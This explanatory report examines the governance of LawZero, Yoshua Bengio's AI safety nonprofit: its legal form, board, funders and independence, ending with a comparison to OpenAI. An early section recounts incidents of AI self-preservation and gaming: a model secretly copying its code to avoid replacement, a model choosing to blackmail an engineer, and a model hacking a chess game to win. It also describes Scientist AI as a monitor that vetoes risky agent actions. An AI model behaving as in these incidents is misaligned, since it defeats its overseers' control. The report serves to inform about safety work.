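# How LawZero Is Governed: Nonprofit Form, Board and Independence

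## What kind of organisation is LawZero?

LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal that works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, launched it on 3 June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. Donations funded LawZero at first. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026), so the rules that govern it now matter to taxpayers as well as donors.

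### Bengio's reasons and the launch

Bengio changed the direction of his research in 2023 because private AI companies were progressing so quickly towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He saw no known way to ensure that such systems would not harm people, whether unprompted or on someone's instructions. In *Introducing LawZero*, he pointed to three incidents. In one experiment, a model learned that a new version was about to replace it and covertly copied its code into the system where that version would run. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 model showed that the model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. A third model, facing certain defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win.

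Bengio interprets such results as signs of an implicit drive for self-preservation. A handful of incidents is weak evidence of such a drive, but his case for a new organisation depends more on incentives. He argues that competition pushes companies and countries to speed up without enough caution, and he wanted an organisation that put safety ahead of commercial aims.

In March 2025 Yoshua Bengio announced that he would step down as scientific director of Mila, the Québec AI institute he had founded, and become its scientific advisor. Mila said this would give him more time for safety research and international policy. Mila also incubated LawZero, which was incorporated in May 2025 and publicly launched the next month with more than 15 researchers. Since then Mila has been LawZero's "operating partner", a term LawZero (2025) did not define in its launch release.

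According to the same release, LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". The release presents its mission as a belief that AI should be "cultivated as a global public good" and that people should develop and use it safely for human flourishing. That statement is not legally binding, because a corporation's legal purpose is the one in its founding documents, which the release does not quote.

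Scientist AI is Bengio's answer to the behaviour in those incidents. The leading companies increasingly build agents, systems that take actions towards a goal. Scientist AI is instead built around a Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements, and should have no stake in the answer. Two features of its training are meant to ensure this. First, developers record what people write as evidence that they wrote it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is recorded only as proof that the company said so, and the Predictor must judge the product's safety separately. Second, the training is "consequence-invariant": nothing that happens in the world as a result of a prediction feeds back into training, so the Predictor has no incentive to manipulate people through its answers. The Predictor could then guard other systems.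 When an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the surrounding software would reject the action if that chance was too high. An outside review, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), treats the idea as an architectural bet that deception and power-seeking should become less likely if growing capability goes into explanation instead of open-ended action. LawZero released a mathematical framework for the argument in July 2026 and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

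Bengio does not think the method is enough by itself. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe technique could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons". Who could control the technique depends partly on corporate law.

### Which law applies

In Canada, the word "nonprofit" covers bodies formed under several different statutes. A group in Montréal can incorporate federally, under the Government of Canada's *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act* (2009), or provincially, usually under Part III of Québec's Companies Act. It is unclear which LawZero chose. Web searches find no entry for it in the federal or Québec register, but this is weak evidence because a general search engine can easily miss entries in registers that have their own search tools. LawZero's launch release does not name a statute, and its *Website Privacy Notice* (2025) gives neither a statute nor a corporation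 number.

A search of the corporate registers would settle the point. The federal database includes nonprofit corporations, according to Corporations Canada's *Search tips*. The Québec register may be the better place to look, since a federal corporation that operates in Québec must register there too. Each file kept by the Registraire des entreprises, the province's business registrar, shows the law under which an enterprise was formed, and nobody can change that entry later. For legal persons, the file also shows the law that governs them now, which can differ because a corporation may move from one statute to another. The file would also confirm the date of incorporation.

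It is also unclear whether LawZero is a registered charity. Under Canadian tax practice, an organisation can be a registered charity or a "non-profit organization", but not both, according to McMaster University Library's guide. Either can be a nonprofit corporation under corporate law, so LawZero's use of the word "nonprofit" does not settle its tax status. The official list of charities would show whether it is registered. The Canada Revenue Agency publishes a registered charity's yearly return but keeps a tax-exempt non-profit organization's return confidential.

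### Members, money and purpose under the federal Act

If LawZero is a federal corporation, it has no share capital, so nobody can own or sell a part of it. Under section 34 of the Act, a corporation also may not distribute profits or property to its members, directors or officers, directly or indirectly, except to further its activities or where the Act permits it. It can still pay salaries and reasonable fees, and it can make a surplus if it keeps the money in the corporation. The rule also doesn't stop a nonprofit corporation from owning shares in an ordinary company that has outside investors, which is roughly what OpenAI's nonprofit did.

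LawZero's members control it. They are the people or bodies entitled to vote on electing directors and on changing the founding documents. They elect directors by ordinary resolution, a simple majority of the votes cast, and can remove a director by the same majority at a special meeting. Under section 7 of the Act, LawZero's articles, its main founding document, can require a larger majority than the Act does for other decisions, but not for removing a director.

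Who the members are therefore matters a great deal, and the Act gives corporations wide freedom to decide this. One individual is enough to incorporate. The by-laws, a corporation's internal rules, set the conditions for membership. In many Canadian nonprofits the directors are the only members, so the board in effect elects itself. A corporation can also give votes to a founder, a partner institution or a wide public membership, and it can create classes of members with different voting rights, which the articles must set out. LawZero could have any of these arrangements, which differ greatly in how easily one person or institution could replace the board.

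The articles must also contain a statement of purpose, which members can change by special resolution. Under the Act, this takes two-thirds of the votes cast, not two-thirds of all members, so if a corporation has nine members and six of them vote, four can change its purpose. LawZero could have protected its purpose by setting a higher threshold in its articles, which the Act allows. Whether it did is probably the most useful fact a reader could learn from them. Without a higher threshold, two-thirds of the votes cast could remove the phrase "global public good", even if it is in the articles.

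The members must also approve, by special resolution, any sale of substantially all the assets outside the ordinary course of activities. In its privacy notice, LawZero reserves the right to transfer personal data if it sells its assets or merges with another entity. Such wording is routine and is not a sign of a plan to do either. A nonprofit corporation can sell what it has built, but section 34 prevents its members, directors or officers from keeping the proceeds.

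### Soliciting status

The federal Act has a stricter set of rules for a "soliciting corporation", roughly one that lives on other people's money. A corporation enters this category when its income from certain sources in a set period passes a set amount. Three sources count:

- gifts that it requested from people other than its own members, directors, officers and employees, and their close families;
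- grants or similar assistance from the federal government, a provincial or municipal government, or one of their agencies;
- gifts from another organisation that itself took in more than the set amount from either of those sources.

Under section 16 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Regulations* (2011), the threshold is C$10,000 in a financial year, and the status then begins at the next annual meeting and lasts about three years.

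Public grants therefore trigger the status, with two qualifications. Only income received counts, so an announced grant has no effect until it is paid. The provision on government grants also covers only Canadian governments, so a grant from Germany would not count under it. Neither point is likely to matter for LawZero. By the time of a later philanthropic grant, it had raised more than US$35 million, thousands of times the threshold. If it asked outsiders for even a small part of that, as a new research organisation almost certainly must, it would be a soliciting corporation even without public money. However, the federal official who administers the Act can, on request, treat a corporation as non-soliciting if that would not harm the public interest.

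A soliciting corporation must have at least three directors, and at least two of them must be neither officers nor employees of the corporation or its affiliates. The Act's definition of "officer" includes the chair of the board as well as the president, so even an unpaid chair from outside would not count towards the two. Someone who works for Mila would count unless Mila is an affiliate of LawZero, which it would be if, for example, it held more than half of the votes for LawZero's directors and could use them to elect a majority of the board. The minimum of two does not rise with the size of the board, so a board of nine could have seven insiders and still comply.

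The rules are stricter when a corporation dissolves. Once a soliciting corporation or a registered charity has paid its debts and returned any property that donors gave on condition of return, it must give what remains to "qualified donees", a tax-law category made up mainly of registered charities and certain public bodies. LawZero could choose in its articles which qualified donees would receive the remainder, but it could not leave the remainder to its founder or members. A corporation that is neither soliciting nor a registered charity may provide in its articles for members to share what is left.

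Some of these rules would differ under Québec law. A Part III company pursues its purposes without financial gain for its members, and changing its letters patent, the Québec counterpart of articles, also requires a two-thirds vote. But Québec has no soliciting category, so receiving public funding would not trigger a requirement to have outside directors or a duty to file accounts.

### What an outsider can look up

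Every federal corporation must prepare annual financial statements for its members. A soliciting corporation must also send them to Corporations Canada before each annual meeting, and anyone can then request them. If its yearly revenue exceeds C$250,000, it needs a full audit. A new corporation has up to 18 months to hold its first annual meeting, so one that incorporated in May 2025 could comply fully and still have no accounts on the public file before late 2026 or even 2027.

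Articles and by-laws are also public at the federal level, because corporations must file both. Filed documents stay on the record even after a corporation dissolves, according to federalcorporation.ca, a private site that republishes data from the federal register. LawZero did not include any of these documents in its launch release. If it is a federal corporation, anyone could get its articles for a small fee and see its purpose, its classes of members, any raised voting thresholds and where its assets would go if it dissolved.

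The names of the members, who have the power to replace LawZero's board, are harder to find. A corporation keeps its register of members itself and does not file it, and only members and creditors have the right to inspect it.

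## Who runs and oversees LawZero?

Two co-presidents run LawZero, a Board of Directors supervises them, and a Global Advisory Council of former heads of government gives advice.

Yoshua Bengio and Sam Ramadori are co-presidents of LawZero. Bengio is also scientific director, and Ramadori is executive director, a title that does not give him a board seat. Ramadori previously led BrainBox AI, which uses AI to make buildings more energy-efficient, and before that worked in private equity, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Samuele Ramadori*. When LawZero hired him, it said he would bring operational and strategic expertise to complement Bengio's scientific leadership.

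LawZero (2026) announced six directors and the council's first member, Stefan Löfven, on 15 January. Jacinda Ardern joined the council on 5 March. The table lists everyone as LawZero announced them, although one director seems to have left since.

| Person | Role at LawZero | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-president and scientific director; member of the board | Turing Award winner; professor at Université de Montréal; founder and scientific advisor of Mila |
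| Sam Ramadori | Co-president and executive director | Former chief executive of BrainBox AI; former private equity investor |
| Maria Eitel | Chair of the board | Founder of the Nike Foundation and of Girl Effect, which works with adolescent girls in poverty; earlier jobs at the White House and Microsoft; former director of the internet company Cloudflare |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Member of the board | Former justice of the California Supreme Court; president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when appointed |
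| Yuval Noah Harari | Member of the board | Historian and author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*; co-founder of Sapienship, a social impact company |
| Valérie Pisano | Member of the board | President and chief executive of Mila; former chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil |
| Sir John Rose | Member of the board | Chief executive of Rolls-Royce Group from 1996 to 2011; senior adviser to the bank Rothschild & Co |
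| Stefan Löfven | Member of the council | Prime minister of Sweden from 2014 to 2021; chair of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute |
| Jacinda Ardern | Member of the council | Prime minister of New Zealand from 2017 to 2023; co-founder of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online |

### Changes since the announcement

The board has probably shrunk from six directors to five. LawZero still listed all six in March 2026, but in June its *Team* page listed only a chair, three other directors, and Bengio under his executive title. Unless the page was incomplete, one of Cuéllar, Harari, Pisano and Rose had left. LawZero does not appear to have announced a departure or a replacement.

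Cuéllar is the board member most likely to have left. On 21 January, six days after LawZero presented its board, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026), the company made him its first chief global affairs officer in August, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. He still held that post in late September, according to the profile *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts to coax the world* (Pho, 2026).

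The dates do not quite match, however. LawZero still listed Cuéllar at least six weeks after he became a trustee, so taking that role did not immediately end his directorship, and the executive job came almost two months after the June page. He may have left while preparing for the new job, or the missing director may be someone else. It would be surprising if he were still on the board now, since a frontier lab executive would be supervising an organisation that exists partly because its founder distrusts the frontier labs' incentives. Both corporate registers list directors, so LawZero's entry would show who is on the board.

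Even the six weeks of overlap raise a question about conflicts of interest. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes the most obvious conflict. But they advise its leadership, and Anthropic builds the kind of agents that LawZero wants Scientist AI to check. When LawZero listed its directors in March, it gave Cuéllar's position at Carnegie but left out the one at Anthropic. Anthropic's January announcement likewise mentioned several of his other posts but not LawZero. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two organisations discussed the overlap privately and found it acceptable.

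LawZero's team page also includes several people who work elsewhere. They include the founder of METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models; the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute; the chief executive of Transluce, an AI research organisation; and academics from Stanford, Toronto and Montréal. They are probably scientific advisers or collaborators with no formal power over LawZero. Neither of LawZero's governance announcements mentions them as a group. *Beth Barnes*, LawZero's biography of METR's founder, was on the site by October 2025, before LawZero announced the board. It describes her career but doesn't mention any role at LawZero.

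### How LawZero chose its directors, and why

Three outside firms helped LawZero recruit the directors and revise its governance structure: the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, and The Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits. Their involvement suggests that the search went beyond the founder's friends. Such firms leave the final choice to the client, so their involvement does not show who at LawZero made it. Bengio said LawZero selected people "first and foremost for their deep commitment to humanity", which is hard for an outsider to check. LawZero has not said who served as directors between its incorporation in May 2025 and the January announcement, although a corporation needs at least one director from the start.

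Bengio told Fortune's Sharon Goldman that the board should help to keep LawZero's mission grounded in democratic values and human rights (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He said LawZero would face "difficult decisions to take that are not just technical". These concern whom to work with, how to share the research, and how to stop it from becoming "a tool of domination".

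LawZero wants AI to be a global public good, which is a reason to publish its methods widely. But a system that accurately predicts the effects of actions could also help a government or company choose harmful ones, which is a reason to withhold some of those methods. Deciding how much to publish takes more than machine-learning expertise, so it makes sense to involve a judge, a historian and former prime ministers.

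LawZero said its board and council would together provide strategic oversight of its operations and protect its mission. Their priorities for the first year were fundraising, strategy for computing power, and a larger global presence. In September 2026 LawZero announced progress on all three, with funding from Canada and Germany, a computing partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, and plans for a Berlin office (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). How much the directors contributed to this progress is not public.

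All three priorities concern growth, and directors of nonprofits often help a young organisation find the money and computers it needs. But the decisions Bengio described to Fortune may require LawZero to turn down a partner or delay a publication. Directors who have spent a year seeking money from funders may find it harder to refuse those funders.

### What directors must do and advisers may do

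LawZero described the board and council as "working closely together" and gave them the same tasks, but their legal roles differ greatly. Directors manage the corporation or supervise those who do. If LawZero is a federal corporation, they must act honestly and in good faith in its best interests, with the care of a reasonably prudent person. A director with a material interest in a contract with LawZero must disclose it and usually may not vote on the contract. Québec law imposes broadly similar duties. A court can hold a director personally liable for breaching these duties.

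Sitting on an advisory council does not by itself give Löfven and Ardern such duties, and they have no vote on the board. LawZero lists them as "governors", a grander title than their published role justifies. The by-laws could require the directors to consult them before certain decisions, but the directors would remain responsible for the outcome. LawZero said in *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) that council posts are voluntary and unpaid.

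Unpaid advisers with established reputations can be frank, since they lose no income if they leave, and a former prime minister's resignation in protest would attract attention. They can also introduce LawZero to governments. Ardern's Christchurch Call brought more than 50 countries together with technology companies and civil society groups, which is close to the kind of cooperation LawZero would need for many countries to adopt its methods. None of this gives the council the power to stop the co-presidents from acting.

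### How independent is the board from Bengio?

Bengio helps supervise an organisation he founded and co-leads. Many companies and nonprofits put their chief executive on the board, and the arrangement works if the other directors can question the chief executive's work and, if necessary, vote for a replacement. This would be unusually hard at LawZero, because its research programme is based on Bengio's ideas and much of its appeal to funders must come from his reputation.

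Pisano's position is less clear-cut. She heads Mila, which Bengio founded and which is LawZero's operating partner, so she has a duty to each side whenever the two negotiate over staff, premises or services. She does not work for LawZero, and Bengio no longer directs research at Mila. But many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, so a dispute between the two would be awkward for almost everyone involved.

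Mila has also gained from Bengio's standing. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract, without competition, for work on the International AI Safety Report. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, who chaired the report. This made practical sense, because the report needed writers who answered to its chair and Mila could employ them. But the arrangement also gives Pisano, as Mila's chief executive, a reason to stay on good terms with him. In her favour, she knows LawZero's work from its beginnings, has her own institution to run, and does not depend on LawZero for her job.

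The other four announced directors, Eitel, Cuéllar, Harari and Rose, have no announced job at LawZero or Mila. Together they could outvote Bengio and Pisano four to two. If Cuéllar has left and nobody has replaced him, the margin is three to two, and one outside director could give Bengio and Pisano a majority by siding with them. If Pisano is the one who left, the margin is four to one. The outsiders keep a majority in every case, although the corporation's members could vote them out.

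An outside chair also helps. A chair normally leads meetings and sets the agenda, so with Eitel as chair, Bengio does not preside over discussions of his own performance. Her career has been in philanthropy, business and public service, and LawZero's biography of her mentions no earlier work with him. The board's secretary, however, comes from management. LawZero's *Justine Gauthier* page lists her as both general counsel and board secretary, and she was previously responsible for legal affairs and corporate governance at Mila. Combining the two jobs is common and saves a small organisation money. But a secretary usually prepares the papers that directors read, and if the directors disagreed with the co-presidents or with Mila, they would probably want their own lawyer.

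The board also has Bengio's outside roles to watch. According to Kahl, he sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act, co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He has also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme that funds a LawZero project he leads. Asked about this in the House of Lords, the government replied that the advisory board does not help choose grants. It did not answer the part of the question about how advisers declare interests or when they step aside.

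Kahl, who makes no allegation against Bengio, objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has to show that it considered how one expert's roles interact. LawZero's directors could fill part of that gap by requiring their scientific director to report every outside post and by deciding when someone else should handle an application.

### Skills on the board

The directors have plenty of experience in philanthropy, law, public communication and running large organisations. Rose ran a major engineering company for 15 years. He also advises energy companies and sits on the investment committee of the British Design Fund, according to BW Group's *Sir John Rose* profile. Harari has sold more than 50 million books. Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier AI models and chairs the Hewlett Foundation. If he left, the board would lose its only judge and its strongest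 link to AI policy.

Technical knowledge is much scarcer, as Bengio is the only director whose published biography includes AI research. Pisano runs a research institute, but her background is in leadership, strategy and human resources. If Bengio told the board that a version of Scientist AI was safe to release, no other director could easily test the claim. A four-to-two majority is less useful when its members must rely on the minority for technical facts. None of the biographies mentions a career in auditing or computer security, which also matter because LawZero is about to spend large public grants and may hold sensitive models.

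The outside scientists on the team page could make up for some of this. Several of them test or study AI models for a living and would know which questions to ask. But the directors would need a way to consult them without going through the co-presidents, and LawZero has not described one.

### What LawZero has not published

LawZero's announcements do not give the directors' terms of office. If it is a federal corporation, no term can run for more than four years without a new election, but one-year terms would let members vote a director out much sooner. The announcements also do not mention committees, so it is unclear whether any group of directors is specifically responsible for accounts, executive pay or the safety of the research. LawZero has said that council members are unpaid, but not whether directors are. It has also not published a conflict-of-interest policy, which would show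 how it handles cases such as Cuéllar's trusteeship or Pisano's two roles.

LawZero has also not said whether the board must approve the release of a model or can halt a line of research. Because it supervises management, the board could almost certainly order either co-president to stop. But directors may meet only a few times a year, and they can't stop a release or a project they don't know about. Requiring a board vote before any model is released would let them decide in time.

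## Does the structure protect LawZero from commercial and government pressure?

LawZero is a nonprofit, so it has no owners to pressure it. Its nonprofit form gives it much less protection from donors, customers, suppliers and governments, which can influence an organisation without owning it. When LawZero first said, in June 2025, that it was "insulated from market and government pressures", its known funding came from private donors. Canada and Germany have since promised several times as much as those donors gave.

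### Who has funded LawZero

LawZero started with about US$30 million in donations. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also reportedly donated. LawZero had 15 staff, and Bengio expected the donations to last about 18 months, or until roughly December 2026.

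The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025 to help it develop benchmarks and algorithms (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). LawZero did not disclose the amount, but it said it had raised more than US$35 million in total, so the grant was probably about US$5 million or less.

Public money came next. On 14 February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, but he did not name a sum. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that LawZero was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff and could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total.

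Canada and Germany announced their commitment of up to C$300 million on 16 September 2026 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. Each will provide half. Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report, put Germany's half at €100 million. Germany's digital ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin. LawZero also intends to use the funding to hire more researchers and secure computing infrastructure.

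### How much of the money is public

If both governments pay in full, about 87% of LawZero's disclosed funding will be public. Government funding would total C$300 million, compared with donations of US$35 million, or about C$47 million at C$1.33 to the US dollar. That rate comes from Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which gives the launch donations as $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. At C$1.40, the public share would be 86%.

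But C$300 million is a maximum. If the governments paid only half of it, the public share would be 76%. If they paid C$47 million, less than a sixth of the maximum, they would match all known donations. The calculation leaves out any donations since August 2025 and the support one of Bengio's projects receives from Britain's Alignment Project.

### Owners and donors

LawZero has no shares and cannot distribute profits, so no investor can buy a stake in it, demand a return or sell it to a competitor. Its freedom from the investor pressure that frontier labs can face is the strongest part of its claim to be insulated. That protection would weaken if LawZero moved its technology into a subsidiary and sold shares in that subsidiary, but there is no sign that it plans to. Having no shares also puts LawZero at a disadvantage in recruiting, because it cannot offer equity to researchers whom frontier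 labs are trying to hire.

Donors have no vote unless LawZero makes them members, but they can restrict a gift to a particular purpose, and they can decide not to give again. The Gates Foundation's grant was for benchmarks and algorithms, which LawZero needed anyway, so the purpose probably didn't distort its research. Many restricted gifts could distort it, because LawZero would have money for the projects donors liked and little for the rest.

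Some of the donated money also comes from fortunes made in technology. Schmidt ran Google and Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, and both companies now have large AI businesses, though this is not evidence that either man's foundation wants to protect them. LawZero had several donors, so it could probably have lost one and carried on. A more serious problem was that it launched with about 18 months of money and had to find new funders by the end of 2026 or shrink, which made it harder to refuse awkward conditions.

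### Customers

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, and its nonprofit form allows it to sell them. The likely customers are organisations that use AI agents and perhaps the companies that build those agents, since Scientist AI could monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Customers could press LawZero to raise the probability of harm at which Scientist AI blocks an action. If the limit were 1%, a company whose agents kept stopping might ask for 5% and threaten to buy a more permissive product. Unlike an ordinary company, LawZero has no shareholders who would profit if it agreed. But it would still have to pay salaries and computing bills, and if sales covered most of them, it would find it hard to refuse. Frontier labs could have extra leverage, because a guardrail for Claude or Gemini may need technical access that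 only Anthropic or Google can give.

Government money reduces this commercial pressure. With C$300 million in government funding, LawZero could lose a large customer and continue its research, and it doesn't need to rush a product to market. But the funding also makes LawZero more dependent on the state.

### Suppliers of computing power

LawZero's partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C will create dedicated infrastructure in Canada, so LawZero should not have to compete with other users for time on those machines. LawZero says it needs the capacity to do its research at scale and wants to anchor its critical infrastructure and expertise in Canada, Alex Riehl reported in the technology news site BetaKit. According to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*, only part of the infrastructure will be in Canada, and it is unclear where the rest will be.

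Nonprofit status does not protect LawZero from a supplier that raises prices, delivers late or puts a bigger customer first. Its protection has to come from the contract and from its ability to switch suppliers. It is unclear what LawZero will pay, how long the partnership will last or who will own the machines. Ownership matters most, because LawZero could lose access to rented machines in a dispute but could at least move machines it owned.

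Hypertec also has commercial AI customers. It is making hardware for a Canadian computing project with the telecoms company Bell and the AI developer Cohere, according to Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*. That project runs on a platform from the American chipmaker Nvidia, so even "sovereign" computing can depend on a foreign company. If LawZero's machines also use Nvidia chips, which is likely because they are so common, a shortage or a change in American export rules could slow its research.

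### What the governments may get in return

Nonprofit status gives LawZero no special protection from governments. They can regulate its research like anyone else's and attach conditions to any money they give it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) says Canada and Germany announced plans "to invest in LawZero", but LawZero has no shares for them to buy. They could still gain formal influence if LawZero made them members or let them nominate directors.

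There is no public sign that it has done either. Neither Fortin nor Unternehmen-Heute reports a government director or observer on the board, government rights over the research results, or a payment schedule. Web searches find no funding agreement, but one probably exists or is under negotiation, because governments rarely hand over this much money without one. The closest thing to a known condition is Germany's intention to fund work at the German site.

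Ottawa's leverage depends a good deal on the form of the Canadian half of the funding. Federal departments can give a grant, which usually has few conditions once approved, or a contribution, which requires the recipient to meet continuing conditions and allows officials to audit the spending. The department could also ask for repayment in some circumstances. The words "up to" fit any of these arrangements. They may mean that LawZero must reach research milestones to get the full amount, or only that the governments will reimburse its actual costs up to a limit.

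Germany's payments to LawZero may be hard to trace. Menhard (2026) found in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* that only three of more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's section of the federal budget clearly concern AI. The ministry said it had €80 million for AI applications in public administration and business. LawZero's €100 million exceeds that, so Germany will probably spread the payments over several years, take them from another part of the budget, or both. The government was still negotiating its 2027 budget in mid-November, and the draft cut the ministry's largest AI line by about 9%. Unless Germany has already made a binding commitment for later years, LawZero could face a new decision about its funding in each budget.

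### The case that one pressure has replaced another

Canada and Germany want more from AI than safety. When they agreed to form a digital alliance in December 2025, their ministers stressed the importance of "commercial champions capable of competing globally", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). That alliance led to the February declaration. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), Solomon called AI foundational to "economic strength and national security", and both countries aimed to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. When Solomon announced the money for LawZero, he said it would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms".

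These aims could conflict with LawZero's own. LawZero wants AI to be a global public good, which could mean giving its methods to American and Chinese companies as well as Canadian and German ones. A minister who funded the research to strengthen domestic industry may want domestic companies to get it first. National security is a harder case because armed forces and intelligence agencies could want Scientist AI's predictions for their own purposes, which is close to the misuse that Bengio wants the board to guard against.

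The same two governments are also supporting Cohere's growth after its merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, and ministers discussed that support together with LawZero's in November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. If LawZero tested Cohere's systems and found them unsafe, publishing the result would embarrass both of its largest funders. Even if nobody in government asked LawZero to keep quiet, managers waiting for the next payment might decide to test another company first.

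LawZero's expansion would make such pressure harder to resist. At launch it expected to spend about US$20 million a year with 15 staff. At that rate, all the donations disclosed by August 2025 would last 21 months. An organisation with more than 200 staff and its own computing infrastructure would presumably spend them much faster. Once LawZero has hired those people and opened the Berlin office, losing the public money would mean dismissing many of them.

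The governments' aims overlap with LawZero's, however. According to Unternehmen-Heute, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the project as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". Bengio's reason for building Scientist AI is similar. Countries that worry about relying on American labs have a good reason to pay for an approach those labs have neglected. As long as they want a safe alternative more than a fast commercial one, they may have little reason to interfere.

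Some supporters would also question whether LawZero should be insulated from government. Be Giant praises the prospect of AI that is "answerable to public institutions". Elected governments arguably have a better claim than investors to influence a powerful technology, and taxpayers should be able to find out how LawZero spends their money. But LawZero can account for its spending without letting ministers decide what it studies or publishes. A funding agreement could protect that independence by guaranteeing LawZero's right to publish and limiting the reasons for which either government could stop paying.

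### How good are the replies?

LawZero does not seem to have answered this objection directly. Its two relevant claims, that its nonprofit form insulates it and that its board and council protect its mission, predate the September commitment. In February its vice-president of development and operations, Catherine Saine, told Hemmadi only that it "looks forward to collaborating" with Ottawa on the next phase of Scientist AI. A defender could add that LawZero has two government funders instead of one, and that it also has private donors, though LawZero does not appear to have made either argument.

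Having two government funders helps if they disagree. Canada could not easily impose a demand that Germany opposed, and an election in one country would not automatically end the other's support. But the two governments negotiated this commitment together, in an alliance with shared aims, so they may well want the same things. Their money is also not fully interchangeable. If Germany intends its half for the Berlin office, Canada's half may not be available to rescue that office, and each government would be close to the sole funder of the work in its own country.

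Because LawZero is a nonprofit, neither government can own it or collect a profit from it. This removes one motive for interference, but the governments' declared motives are security, industrial strength and independence from foreign suppliers, and they can pursue these without owning shares. Their main power is to stop funding LawZero, which they can do with or without equity.

Private donations protect LawZero better in principle, since donors could pay for research that a government disliked. The known donations are too small to fund such research for long, and LawZero has probably spent much of the money. New gifts would help more if donors left them unrestricted, so that LawZero could use them to replace any public funding it lost.

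Of these protections, only the board can refuse a condition. Most of the announced directors don't work at LawZero or Mila, so they don't depend on a government grant for a salary there. But the directors also have a duty to keep LawZero solvent, and a refusal that led to mass layoffs would be hard to justify unless the condition threatened its mission. A reserve large enough to cover a year without public money would make refusing more realistic, but it is not known whether LawZero has one.

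## How does LawZero differ from OpenAI and Anthropic?

LawZero depends on donors and governments for money. OpenAI and Anthropic took money from investors, and both tried to keep those investors from controlling what the companies built. OpenAI at first limited how much investors could earn. Today both companies are public benefit corporations, and at each one a separate body that includes no ordinary investors chooses most or all of the directors.

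### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no investors, much like LawZero. By its own account it received about US$130 million in total donations, far too little to pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The cap was 100 times their money for the first investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones.

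Under the 100-fold cap, someone who invested US$10 million could receive at most US$1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned US$3 billion, the remaining US$2 billion went to the nonprofit. If it earned US$400 million, the investor kept everything. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history.

OpenAI relied on other rules to control the subsidiary day to day. The nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and a law professor, argues that these two rules together made the mission legally enforceable. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit's board, which had full control of the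 business.

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety, so investors were not overturning a safety decision. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last because the staff and investors it depended on wanted him back.

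### What a public benefit corporation must do

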